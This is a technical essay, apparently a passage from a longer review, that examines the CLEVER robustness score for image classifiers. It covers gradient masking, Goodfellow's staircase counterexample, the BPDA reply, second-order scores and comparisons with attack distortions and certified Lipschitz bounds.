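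The ImageNet results give little support for using the score to rank networks, even if its absolute values are ignored. With random targets, CW needed the largest changes on ResNet-50 (0.647), then MobileNet (0.603), then Inception-v3 (0.595). The scores put the three networks in the opposite order. The orders also disagree for the other two kinds of target. The scores could still have the right order for random targets, because the CW averages are close together and are only upper bounds, but these tests give no reason to think they do.

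Across the eleven networks, the average l2 CLEVER score ranges from a sixth of the CW distortion to more than twice that distortion, so no single scaling factor would convert the scores into CW distortions.

### Could the flat part of bounded ReLU explain its scores?

Bounded ReLU is min(max(0, x), t), so its output stays at the ceiling t once the input passes t. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat proposed it as a defence in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and set t = 1 in their tests. They reasoned that a small change to an image can grow as it passes from layer to layer, and that a ceiling would stop this growth. They also proved that the ceiling limits how far the outputs can move, whatever the network's weights. However, this limit applies to changes of any size and doesn't determine how small a change can alter the label.

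The Lipschitz theorem still holds for bounded ReLU, which has kinks but no jumps. Sampling could be harder, though, because a unit whose input is above 1 outputs exactly 1 and has zero gradient. If many units are in this flat range at most of the sampled points, the sampled gradient norms will be small even if the margin falls steeply elsewhere in the ball, and CLEVER will underestimate L. An attack has a better chance of finding the steep places because it searches for points where the margin is lower instead of sampling at random.

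This explanation is an inference, as Weng and colleagues did not investigate why the scores were so high, but several of their results fit it. The bounded ReLU network on MNIST had the lowest pass rates in the goodness-of-fit test, and only its scores depended noticeably on the number of samples. The l2 scores from Wood and Zhang's slope-based method are also consistent with it. Before capping, they averaged between 24 and 52 for this network, against 8 to 10 for the undefended CNN. Slopes between random points were therefore roughly three to five times smaller relative to the margin than on the undefended CNN, while the CW attack needed slightly smaller changes.

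Bounded ReLU lowered the scores on CIFAR-10, which is a problem for the explanation. Perhaps fewer units reached the ceiling there, because moving to a random point near the surface of an l2 ball of radius 5 changes a typical CIFAR-10 value by only about 0.09, compared with about 0.18 for a typical MNIST pixel. Testing this would require counting the units at the ceiling, both at the sampled points and on the way to the adversarial examples.

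### Do the two defences make the networks more robust?

Both defences raised the score, except for bounded ReLU on CIFAR-10, and Weng and colleagues took this as a sign that the defended networks were more robust. That inference assumes that the score measures robustness correctly, which the tests were supposed to establish. The attack results in the same tables give a partly independent check.

For bounded ReLU on MNIST, the results contradict the claim. Compared with the undefended CNN, the l2 score rises from 1.257 to 3.312 for the least likely class, from 1.227 to 2.565 for a random class and from 0.987 to 1.583 for the second-ranked class, while the CW distortion falls by 1% to 7%. In l-infinity, the score rises by 67% to 186%, while the I-FGSM distortion falls by 7% to 12%. The only attack figures that rise are the l2 distortions from targeted I-FGSM, and these are weak evidence of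 robustness because CW found much closer adversarial examples on the same network.

Weng and colleagues concluded that bounded ReLU was ineffective on CIFAR-10, where the CLEVER score and the CW distortion both fell. If they had read the MNIST attack results the same way, they would have concluded the same about MNIST.

An earlier test had found almost no benefit from bounded ReLU. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, could not get the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its published description and attacked 1,000 images with random targets. Bounded ReLU alone raised the average l2 distortion from 2.04 to 2.14 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10. The proposed defence also added Gaussian noise to the training images, which helped a little more, but the unmodified attack still succeeded every time. Neither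 team measured a gain in robustness under attack close to the doubling suggested by the MNIST scores.

Defensive distillation is a less clear case. It trains a second network on the class probabilities of the first. Training divides all class scores by a "temperature" before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the second network drops this division when in use. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that training at a temperature of 100 made the class scores roughly a hundred times larger. This made the softmax gradient so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to zero, and older attacks got stuck.

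CLEVER avoids this problem because it computes the margin from the class scores before the softmax. Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies both the margin and its gradient by 100, so their ratio doesn't change. The distilled networks' higher CLEVER scores must therefore have another cause.

On MNIST, distillation raised the l2 CLEVER score by 9% to 35% and the CW distortion by 3% to 12%. In l-infinity, the score rose for all three kinds of target, but the distortions from both attacks fell. For the second-ranked class, for example, the I-FGSM distortion fell from 0.211 to 0.165. These results are therefore weak evidence that distillation increased robustness in l2, and they suggest that it reduced robustness in l-infinity.

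The claim is best supported on CIFAR-10. With random targets, distillation roughly doubled the l2 score (0.146 to 0.307), and the CW distortion rose by two-thirds (0.372 to 0.624). I-FGSM also needed larger changes in both norms, although the l2 increase was only about 5% when the target was the second-ranked class. The attack distortions are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so they might have risen partly because the distilled network is harder to attack, even if its adversarial examples are no further away. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, had already adapted an attack to distilled MNIST networks and reached the chosen class on 96.4% of images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. They concluded that distilled networks were no better protected against targeted attacks than ordinary ones.

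## Goodfellow's staircase function

The bounded ReLU scores suggested that random sampling can miss a network's steep regions when the network also has flat ones. In April 2018 Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, built a counterexample to CLEVER based on this effect. He added a step that rounds the input to a fragile network. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER gives the network its highest possible score.

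### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients uninformative without making the model robust. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Goodfellow co-wrote. One of the paper's examples is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. The label is constant over whole regions, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. But adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original too.

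An attacker can also train a substitute network on the target's outputs and use the substitute's gradients. In one test, the target had been trained on adversarial examples with changes of 0.15 per pixel. A direct attack using the target's gradients, with changes of 0.3, fooled it 10% of the time, but adversarial examples from the substitute fooled it 39% of the time. Knowing the target's gradients should never make an attacker less successful, so those gradients must have been misleading.

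Some defences mask gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways this happens: non-differentiable or numerically unstable steps leave the gradient missing or wrong, random steps make it noisy, and very deep computations make it vanish or explode. Seven of the nine defences they examined from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 relied on one of these effects. Their attacks broke six of them completely and the other partially.

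Training can also cause masking unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that adversarial training can make a network's loss curve sharply around data points, so that a single step along the gradient makes a weak attack. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on a one-step attack. The network kept 77% accuracy against that attack but 0% against AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks, at the same perturbation size. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then fails.

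Masking raises the CLEVER score only if it makes the sampled gradients small, because CLEVER uses the gradient's norm and ignores its direction, which an attack needs. Gomes found that the loss of masked networks rises sharply near the data and then drops again, and he expected larger gradient norms as a result. If the margin behaves like the loss, CLEVER should give such networks lower scores. Goodfellow's definition of masking includes noisy and misdirected gradients, but his counterexample uses only gradients that are too small.

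### Rounding the input

The staircase function is

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number and c is the number of steps per unit of brightness. It acts on each pixel separately, and the classifier's margin changes from g(x) to g(h(x)). With c = 255, a pixel value of 0.5 becomes 128/255, or about 0.502, and so does every other value above 127/255 and up to 128/255.

The staircase function hardly changes the classifier. Ordinary image files already store brightness in multiples of 1/255, so the function leaves their pixels unchanged. It moves any other pixel value by less than 0.004, or at most 0.11 in l2 over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average change of 2.0 on the undefended MNIST network with random targets, so an adversarial example slightly past the decision boundary should still work.

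However, as with any jump, random points almost surely miss the edges of the steps. All 512,000 sampled gradients are therefore zero, which makes the estimate of L zero, and CLEVER returns the cap, R. Weng and colleagues used R = 5, which gives a score 2.5 times the average distance at which the attack on the MNIST network succeeded. For their undefended CIFAR-10 network, the score would be 13 times the corresponding distance.

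Researchers have proposed real defences of this kind. Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel with fewer brightness levels, which is a staircase with wider steps. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, the attack that its designers had built for it left the network with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced the missing gradient with a smooth approximation and reduced the accuracy to 0%. The steps can also be inside the network. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes binarised networks, which restrict their internal values to two levels, as prone to masking and only apparently robust.

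### Ramps in place of jumps

Goodfellow noted that the theorem behind CLEVER does not cover functions with jumps, so he replaced each jump with a straight ramp of width δ. The new function has kinks but no jumps, so the theorem applies. As δ approaches zero, so does the chance that a fixed number of samples will include a non-zero gradient.

Let ρ be the fraction of each step that the ramp takes up. A ramp climbs 1/c over a width of ρ/c, so its slope is 1/ρ. Where every pixel is on a ramp, the gradient of the margin is 1/ρ times as large as in the original network, by the chain rule, so the true L grows as 1/ρ. If the theorem guaranteed a distance of 1.2 for the original network, it would guarantee about 0.24 with ρ = 0.2, and almost nothing with very steep ramps. These guarantees are still correct, so the error comes only from the estimate of L.

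Goodfellow did not calculate how narrow the ramps would have to be, so the following estimate is not his. Sampling in a ball of radius 5 moves a typical MNIST pixel by about 0.18, or 46 steps, so a share ρ of all sampled pixel values should land on ramps. The sample contains 784 × 512,000, or about 4 × 10⁸, pixel values.

| ρ | Expected pixel values on ramps | Chance that all samples miss | True L, relative to the original |
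|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 million | practically 0 | 5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 400 | practically 0 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.4 | 67% | 1 billion |
| 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 | 99% | 40 billion |

The top row is the function Goodfellow drew, with ramps a fifth as wide as the steps. His caption gives the probability of a zero derivative as 1 − δ, which makes sense for a single number if δ is the ramp's share of a step. An image has a zero gradient only if none of its pixels fall on a ramp. For 784 pixels and ρ = 0.2, the probability is about 10⁻⁷⁶.

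These wide ramps would lower the score. On average, 157 of a sample's 784 pixels are on ramps, and each contributes five times its original derivative. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, its l2 norm grows by a factor of about √5, so the score falls to about 45% of its original value. The estimate of L is still too low, since the true constant has grown by a factor of 5, but the lower score would not make the network look robust.

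With narrower ramps, a single sampled pixel landing on a ramp is enough to reveal the steep slope. At ρ = 10⁻⁹, one such hit multiplies the pixel's derivative by a billion, and the upper end of the fitted distribution cannot lie below the largest gradient norm in the data. CLEVER would return R in about two-thirds of runs and nearly zero in the rest. High dimension helps CLEVER here because every extra pixel is another chance to land on a ramp.

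To hide the ramps with 99% probability, ρ must be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which makes each ramp about 10⁻¹³ wide. Single precision, the 32-bit format in which most networks of the time ran, can't represent a ramp that narrow except at zero. Just below 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, about 600,000 times the width of the ramp. The gaps are smaller for dark pixels, but at 1/255 they are still nearly 5,000 times too wide. A ramp wide enough to contain even one gap just below 1 would need a ρ of at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the samples would then land on about 6,000 ramps.

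Goodfellow is right in exact arithmetic. For any number of samples and any probability below 1, some Lipschitz function fools CLEVER with at least that probability. Double precision is also enough for the narrowest ramp in the table, since nearly 900 double-precision numbers fit on it. In single precision, ramps that narrow become jumps, so the network computes a discontinuous staircase, which the theorem already excludes.

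Steep ramps are not the best way to make his point, though. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the margin is

1 − 2 · max(0, s − 1.5),

where s is how far the input has moved in one particular direction. This takes a single ReLU unit. L is 2, so the theorem guarantees a distance of 0.5, and the minimum distortion is 2. In a ball of radius 5 with 784 dimensions, a random point typically moves only about 0.18 in any given direction. The chance that even one of 512,000 points moves more than 1.5 is about two in a trillion. CLEVER would see only zero gradients and return 5, for a function that is gently sloped, Lipschitz and easy to represent in single precision. Trained networks are unlikely to be perfectly flat everywhere else, but the example shows that the failure needs neither jumps nor extreme slopes.

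### Is every function on a computer a staircase?

Goodfellow also argued that the Lipschitz condition can never hold in practice. A computer rounds every number to a finite number of bits, so any function it computes is either constant or changes in jumps. On this view, every network run on a computer is a staircase function.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, agrees that a network run in floating point, the usual computer format for fractions, is not a Lipschitz function. Whether this is true depends slightly on what counts as an input. If only numbers the computer can represent count, there are finitely many pairs of inputs, so the steepest slope between them is finite, though it may be enormous. If any real number counts and the computer rounds it first, the function has jumps and so is not Lipschitz.

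Rounding alone does not make CLEVER fail the way the staircase does. If it did, CLEVER would return R for every network, but the average l2 scores in the 2018 tests were all well below R. This is because backpropagation applies the derivative formulas of the exact functions, with small rounding errors, and does not measure the tiny jumps that rounding creates. Weng and colleagues later used this argument to defend CLEVER.

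Rounding can still make a guarantee false. Murray tested the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025), which uses a proven upper bound on L and does its own arithmetic exactly. The certified networks ran in single precision, however, and he found inputs whose class changed within the certified distance, but only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, his search of the certified test images found no errors on normally trained networks.

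He then tampered with the networks. In the MNIST network, he added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in single precision the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier issued certificates for 9,549 test images at a distance of 0.3, and the search found counterexamples to 24 of them. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of change, it found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9%. So Goodfellow's premise is sound, but its consequences are tiny unless someone deliberately enlarges them.

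His example of a saturated sigmoid unit is more relevant to CLEVER. A sigmoid turns its input z into σ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its slope is σ(1 − σ). Once z passes about 17, single precision rounds σ to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0. If a network's answer depends on such units, CLEVER measures a gradient of zero even though a large enough change to z would alter the answer. Goodfellow notes that in 2017 Brendel and Bethge saw this kind of saturation interfere with attacks.

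Even without rounding, CLEVER would return R here unless some samples reached the steep part of the sigmoid. The exact slope at z = 17 is about 0.00000004, and a margin of 1 divided by a gradient that small is still far above the cap R. Rounding does more harm to a gradient-based attack, because the attack could rescale and follow a tiny gradient but not a gradient of zero.

### Failure without warning

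Goodfellow's last criticism is that users get no warning of these failures, so someone who gets a high score doesn't know whether the network is robust or the method has failed. He concluded that CLEVER has the same flaw as testing with attacks. In one respect the flaw is worse in CLEVER, because a failed attack still gives a true upper bound, though a loose one, while a failed CLEVER run gives a supposed lower bound that may be false.

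Silent failures also occur in programs that are supposed to overestimate L. Tobler and colleagues examined an earlier certifier that multiplies the norms of a network's layers. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the true Lipschitz constant about the same. A bug then made the certifier compute constants that were far too small. The certifier reported that an ordinary MNIST network was both correct and robust on 98.42% of test images, for l2 changes of up to 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. Even without the bug, rounding could reduce the computed constant to 0 when the weights were very small.

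A CLEVER score exactly equal to R is a partial warning that the score may overstate robustness. In the 2018 l2 tests, where R was 5, a score of 5 would have stood out. It would be even easier to spot in the l-infinity version, since no pixel can change by more than 1. But R can also be the correct score if the user picks a small radius.

The sampled gradients are more informative than the score. If all 512,000 are exactly zero, either something is wrong or the margin is flat at every point CLEVER sampled. The goodness-of-fit test that Weng and colleagues ran would also catch this case. When all 500 batch maxima are identical, any continuous distribution function differs from the empirical one by at least 0.5 at some point, and the test rejects the fit when the gap exceeds about 0.06. However, the test is not part of the algorithm, so a user has to think of running it.

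Partial masking passes all three checks. Suppose a designer feeds the network a blend of 95% staircase and 5% original image, 0.95·h(x) + 0.05·x. The blend differs from the image by less than 0.004 per pixel, so the network is about as fragile as before. But the sampled gradients are a twentieth of their former size, so the score is 20 times as high. For the undefended CIFAR-10 network with random targets, the average score would rise from 0.146 to about 2.9, nearly eight times the average attack distortion of 0.372. That score is well below R, none of the gradients need be zero, and the batch maxima fit a reverse Weibull distribution as well as before because they have all shrunk by the same factor.

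Checks other than CLEVER can help detect masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues list several signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks with it, random search succeeds where gradient attacks fail, allowing larger changes doesn't help the attacker, and attacks sometimes fail even when the changes are unlimited. They warn that the list may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers were using it as a conclusive test and argued that it can't serve as one. Any of these signs is therefore a good reason to distrust a high CLEVER score, but finding none doesn't show that the score is right.

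Masking is easier to handle when the user knows about it. Goodfellow accepted that someone who knows about a staircase could remove it and get a reasonable estimate. Weng and colleagues based their reply on a similar idea, BPDA, which keeps the staircase but computes gradients as if it were the identity function.

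## The authors' reply of October 2018

Weng and colleagues replied to Goodfellow in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, which a signal-processing conference accepted in October 2018. They combined CLEVER with BPDA and claimed this "safely eliminated" his concerns. BPDA stops a staircase from pushing the score up to R, but the new score applies to the network behind the staircase and gives no guarantee for the two together. The paper also introduced a second-order score, which still relies on sampling.

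Co-author Huan Zhang (huanzhang12) was blunter in the README of the original code, *CLEVER*, where he called Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable to our paper".

### Sampling through the transformation

Let h be the transformation, so that the network receives h(x) instead of x and the margin is g(h(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient of this margin is the slope of h times the gradient of g at h(x). BPDA replaces the slope of h, which is zero for a staircase, with 1, so the algorithm runs as follows:

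1. Draw a random point x from the ball around x₀.
2. Apply the transformation to get h(x).
3. Compute the gradient of g at h(x), stopping backpropagation before it reaches the transformation.
4. Record the norm of this gradient and continue with the usual CLEVER algorithm.

For example, suppose a made-up margin g(x) = 0.9 − 2x has a single input, with x₀ = 0 and R = 1, and h rounds the input up to the next tenth. The sampled point 0.234 becomes 0.3. Ordinary backpropagation gives a gradient of 0 at this point, but BPDA gives −2, as it does at every other point. The estimate of L is therefore 2, and the score is 0.9/2 = 0.45 instead of the 1 obtained with ordinary backpropagation.

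For the network without the staircase, 0.45 is exactly right. With the staircase, every input above 0.4 becomes at least 0.5, where the margin is negative, so adversarial examples begin at 0.4 and the score is too high. The score can also be too low. If x₀ is 0.01, the staircase moves it to 0.1, so the margin is 0.7 and the score is 0.35, but adversarial examples begin 0.39 away.

Athalye and colleagues designed BPDA for attacks, where they found that an inexact gradient usually just means more iterations. The attacker can also run the real classifier on the finished image, with the transformation in place, to confirm that the attack worked. CLEVER has no such check, because it computes the score directly from the approximate gradient. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) describes BPDA as a heuristic, and relying on a heuristic is more worrying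 for a lower bound than for an attack.

### The DenseNet-121 test

Weng and colleagues tested the method on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. They picked 100 validation images at random, skipped any that the network misclassified, and used 200 batches of 1,024 points for each image and target class. They tested two transformations: reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 by setting the lower five bits to zero, and JPEG compression at quality 75. The table gives the average l2 scores, with the average distortions from the CW attack in the last row.

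| | Ranked second | Random | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| CW distortion | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

Weng and colleagues give a single CW distortion for each target and do not name the network they attacked. It was almost certainly the one without a transformation, since attacks on all three versions would have produced three distortions per target. The comparison therefore supports only the scores in the first row, which are about two-thirds of the distortions. They report no attacks on the transformed versions that could be used to check the scores in the second and third rows.

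The team concluded that the transformations do not increase the network's "intrinsic" robustness, because the scores did not noticeably rise. They fell by 22% to 28% with 3-bit colour and by 19% to 22% with JPEG, although users should expect "roughly the same" score according to the README. The transformed images may have had smaller margins, or the network may have been steeper around them. The paper does not report margins and gradient norms separately, so we can't tell which.

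The conclusion may well be true, but this test could hardly have contradicted it. BPDA treats every transformation as the identity, so the score is unaffected by whether a transformation cancels small changes.

Athalye and colleagues provide better evidence that these defences are weak. They used BPDA to attack both transformations on Inception-v3 and reached the target class every time. However, they allowed a root-mean-square change of 0.005 according to their results table, or 0.05 according to their text. Even the smaller figure is an l2 distance of about 2.6 for a 299 × 299 pixel image, seven times the highest score in the transformed rows. A change that large can't show whether a score of 0.1 or 0.35 is a valid lower bound.

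The DenseNet scores were computed from 204,800 gradients per image and target. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) also evaluates a DenseNet-121, but samples only 100 points around each input, with R = 0.1. With that R, no average in the table could have exceeded 0.1.

### What the BPDA score bounds

Suppose the score s is a correct lower bound for the network without the transformation, measured from the image it receives, h(x₀). The margin then stays positive as long as the network's input moves less than s from h(x₀). But an attacker changes the image before the transformation, so to get a guarantee for the whole model, we need to know how far a change δ can move the transformed image.

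Let e(x) = h(x) − x be the error that the transformation introduces. By the triangle inequality,

‖h(x₀ + δ) − h(x₀)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + ‖e(x₀ + δ) − e(x₀)‖.

The whole model is therefore safe if ‖δ‖ is less than s minus the largest possible value of the last term. For an exact identity function, this term is zero, so the whole model is safe if ‖δ‖ is less than s.

For 3-bit colour, the term is far larger than the score. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, setting the lower five bits to zero reduces a value by up to 31/255, or about 0.12. DenseNet-121 takes 150,528 values per image, so truncation can move the image by up to 0.12 × √150,528, or about 47 in l2. The truncation errors before and after the change can also differ by up to 47. Subtracting 47 from a score between 0.10 and 0.35 leaves a negative number, which gives no certificate for the transformed model. Even Goodfellow's barely visible staircase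 with 255 steps could contribute about 1.5, which is also larger than these scores.

This is a worst case, but truncation can amplify small changes. It leaves a pixel value of 32 unchanged but turns 31 into 0, so lowering a stored 32 by one level, or 1/255, lowers the network's input by 32/255. Within an l2 distance of 0.102, the average score for 3-bit colour and the second-ranked class, an attacker could lower 679 values by one level each. If all of them started just above a threshold, the network's input would move by about 3.3, or 16 times the average CW distortion for the same target. An image with evenly spread brightness would have about 4,100 such values. The score therefore doesn't rule out an adversarial example within 0.102, though this calculation doesn't prove that one exists, because the changes would also have to reduce the margin.

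JPEG is harder to bound because it rounds the frequency components of small blocks rather than individual pixels. It has the same problem, because two nearly identical images can fall on different sides of a rounding threshold.

The argument has another gap. The theorem requires the largest gradient norm along the whole straight line between two transformed images, including points between the brightness levels. With 3-bit colour, BPDA computes gradients only at images made of the eight allowed levels, so the sample never includes the points in between.

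The score is still useful for detecting when a transformation hides a fragile network. If CLEVER returns R with ordinary gradients and 0.1 with BPDA, the high score came from the transformation's missing gradient. A designer can then attack the complete model, using BPDA to guide the search and the real transformation to check the result.

### White-box access and the other arguments

Weng and colleagues argue that CLEVER is a white-box tool, meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. The code relies on that knowledge because the user has to name the input transformation, which can be bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression or PNG compression. This answers Goodfellow's staircase example as long as the user knows that the network contains a staircase.

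It does not answer his complaint about silent failures. A designer can have the source code and every weight without knowing which of a network's many units have saturated, or whether training has made the gradients uninformative. BPDA also needs a suitable replacement function. The identity is a natural choice for a transformation that leaves an image almost unchanged, but not for an internal unit that outputs only −1 or 1. One could replace the unit's jump with tanh(z), whose slope is at most 1, or with tanh(10z), whose slope reaches 10. Either might guide an attack well enough, but if every path from input to output passes through such units, the CLEVER scores could differ by a factor of up to ten.

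The reply also says that CLEVER avoids saturated sigmoid units because it uses logits, the class scores before the softmax. Using logits avoids saturation in the softmax output, which defensive distillation can cause, but Goodfellow was writing about sigmoid units inside the network. When those units saturate, the gradient of a logit with respect to the input can still vanish.

Another argument is that random sampling is likely to escape a region of masked gradients around the image. In 150,528 dimensions, almost every random point in a ball of radius 5 is nearly 5 from the centre, so few samples would fall in a small flat patch around the centre. This helps with masking that training has created close to the data points, but not when the flat region fills most of the ball, as it does for a staircase function, which is flat almost everywhere.

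Finally, the team attributes Goodfellow's concern to finite differences, which estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring the change in output. An attacker without access to the network's code has to estimate gradients this way. For a staircase with 255 steps and an input change of 0.0001, the estimated slope is 0 about 97% of the time and 39 otherwise. CLEVER avoids this problem by using backpropagation, a form of automatic differentiation. This also answers the claim that rounding makes every network a staircase. But the exact derivative of a real staircase is also zero, so automatic differentiation alone gives CLEVER nothing to measure, which is why the team needed BPDA.

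### The second-order score

The other half of the paper replaces the theorem behind CLEVER with a second-order version. The original theorem assumes that the margin falls at its steepest rate all the way from x₀. The new one uses the actual slope at x₀ and a bound on how quickly that slope can change. It requires the margin to have second derivatives, as it does in networks with smooth activations such as tanh, sigmoid and softplus.

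Taylor's theorem gives, for some s between 0 and 1,

g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + ∇g(x₀)·δ + ½ δᵀH(x₀ + sδ)δ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Let G be the lq norm of the gradient at x₀, with q the dual of p as before. Let K be the largest norm of H anywhere in the ball, where the norm of a matrix is the largest lq norm of Hv over all vectors v with lp norm 1. Applying Hölder's inequality to both terms gives

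g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − G·‖δ‖ − ½K·‖δ‖².

The right-hand side is a downward parabola in ‖δ‖. It reaches zero at its positive root, so the guaranteed distance is

min( (−G + √(G² + 2K·g(x₀)))/K, R ).

The theorem as printed uses the lp norm for G, but its proof uses the lq norm, which is correct. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives the same formula with the lq norm, the dual of lp. The two norms are the same for l2, the only case Weng and colleagues tested, but for l-infinity the printed version can give a false guarantee. For example, if a linear margin equals 1 at x₀ and has gradient (3, 4), an l-infinity change of 1/7 brings it to zero, but the printed version would guarantee that no change smaller than 1/4 could do so.

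The second-order formula can give a much larger guarantee than the first-order one. For g(x) = 1 − x − x², with x₀ = 0 and R = 1, the slope reaches 3 in magnitude inside the ball, so the first-order guarantee is 1/3. With G = 1 and K = 2, the second-order guarantee is (−1 + √5)/2, or about 0.618, which is also the true minimum distortion.

A small ripple in g can reverse the result. If g(x) = 1 − x + 0.01·sin(100x), the slope is never steeper than 2, so the first-order guarantee is 0.5. But the ripple makes K about 100, and since G is zero at x₀, the second-order guarantee is only √0.02, or about 0.14. Entesari and colleagues show that the second-order guarantee is at least as large as the first-order guarantee r whenever K ≤ 2(g(x₀) − G·r)/r².

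### Results on the tanh network

Weng and colleagues compared the two scores on a seven-layer CIFAR network with tanh activations and 72.6% validation accuracy. They used 100 batches of 200 points for each score. They computed the norm of each sampled Hessian by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. The l2 averages were as follows.

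| Target | CW distortion | First-order score | Second-order score | Images with a higher second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked second | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% |
| Random | 0.264 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% |
| Least likely | 0.310 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% |

The second-order score helps most when the target is the second-ranked class. This makes sense because the margin is usually smaller there, so the boundary is closer and curvature has less effect. On images where the second-order score was higher, it exceeded the first-order score by 58% on average, but the average over all images rose only from 0.024 to 0.026. The gains must have been mostly on images with low scores, or the losses on the other 18% must have been large.

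All six average scores are between a seventh and about a quarter of the average attack distortions. The paper does not count how many images have a score above their attack distortion, so these results are weaker evidence than the image-by-image comparison on ImageNet. The team suggests that the second-order score is probably more accurate where it is higher. That would follow if K and L were known exactly, because the larger of two valid lower bounds is closer to the true value. When K and L are estimates, a higher score may just mean that the sample missed more of the curvature.

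### Does sampling the Hessian avoid the original problem?

The second-order score can also overstate robustness, because it depends on K, another maximum over the ball that is estimated by sampling. The samples can miss the most curved point just as they can miss the steepest one, and stopping power iteration early makes a Hessian's norm look smaller than it is. An underestimate of K makes the score too high. Fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the samples has the same weaknesses as before. For a staircase function, the gradient at x₀ and every sampled Hessian are zero, so the second-order score is also R.

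The error is often smaller than with the first-order method, though. If that method underestimates L by a factor of four, its score is four times too high, unless the cap R reduces it. In the example with g(x) = 1 − x − x², underestimating K by a factor of four raises the distance only from 0.618 to 0.828. Even K = 0 would give no more than g(x₀)/G, which is 1 here. But if the image lies in a flat region, the slope G at x₀ is close to zero and the score can again rise to R.

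Later work replaced the sampled K with proven bounds. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) computes a bound from the weights of fully connected networks with smooth activations. On ordinarily trained MNIST networks with sigmoid units, the average l2 certificate was 0.485 for two layers, 0.069 for three and 0.0045 for four. The certificate shrinks so quickly because the bound for deeper networks multiplies the norms of the layers, as the loose bounds on L do. Penalising curvature during training raised the averages to 0.85, 1.08 and 1.05 and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Entesari and colleagues extend proven curvature bounds to more general layered networks and to other norms.

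Neither these curvature bounds nor the second-order score carries over to deep ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists, and random points almost never land on a kink. Sampling would therefore give K = 0 and a score of g(x₀)/G, up to the cap, however sharply the margin steepens at the next kink. The first-order theorem still holds for functions with kinks, but the second-order score is unreliable for them because sampling misses the kinks, just as it misses jumps when computing the original score.

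## ReLU networks checked against exact and certified Lipschitz constants

The original CLEVER score is unaffected when its samples miss the kinks in a ReLU network. The network is linear between kinks, and its steepest slope always occurs on one of these linear pieces, so a single sampled point on the steepest piece gives L exactly. But that piece may be too small for random points to hit. For small networks, other programs can compute L or the minimum distortion exactly, and researchers have used them to measure CLEVER's error.

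### The slope at a kink

Take a made-up margin with one input,

g(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 0.5).

Its slope is 0 for x < 0, −1 for 0 < x < 0.5, and −4 for x > 0.5. It has no ordinary gradient at x = 0.5.

Weng and colleagues used one-sided slopes to handle such points, but their proof covers only ReLU networks. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved a similar result for every Lipschitz function, including functions with several outputs. They use the Clarke gradient, a set of gradients that exists even at a kink. It contains the limits of the ordinary gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. At x = 0.5 the limits are −1 and −4, so the Clarke gradient is the interval from −4 to −1. Where g is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary gradient. For a function with several outputs, the set consists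 of matrices and is called the generalised Jacobian.

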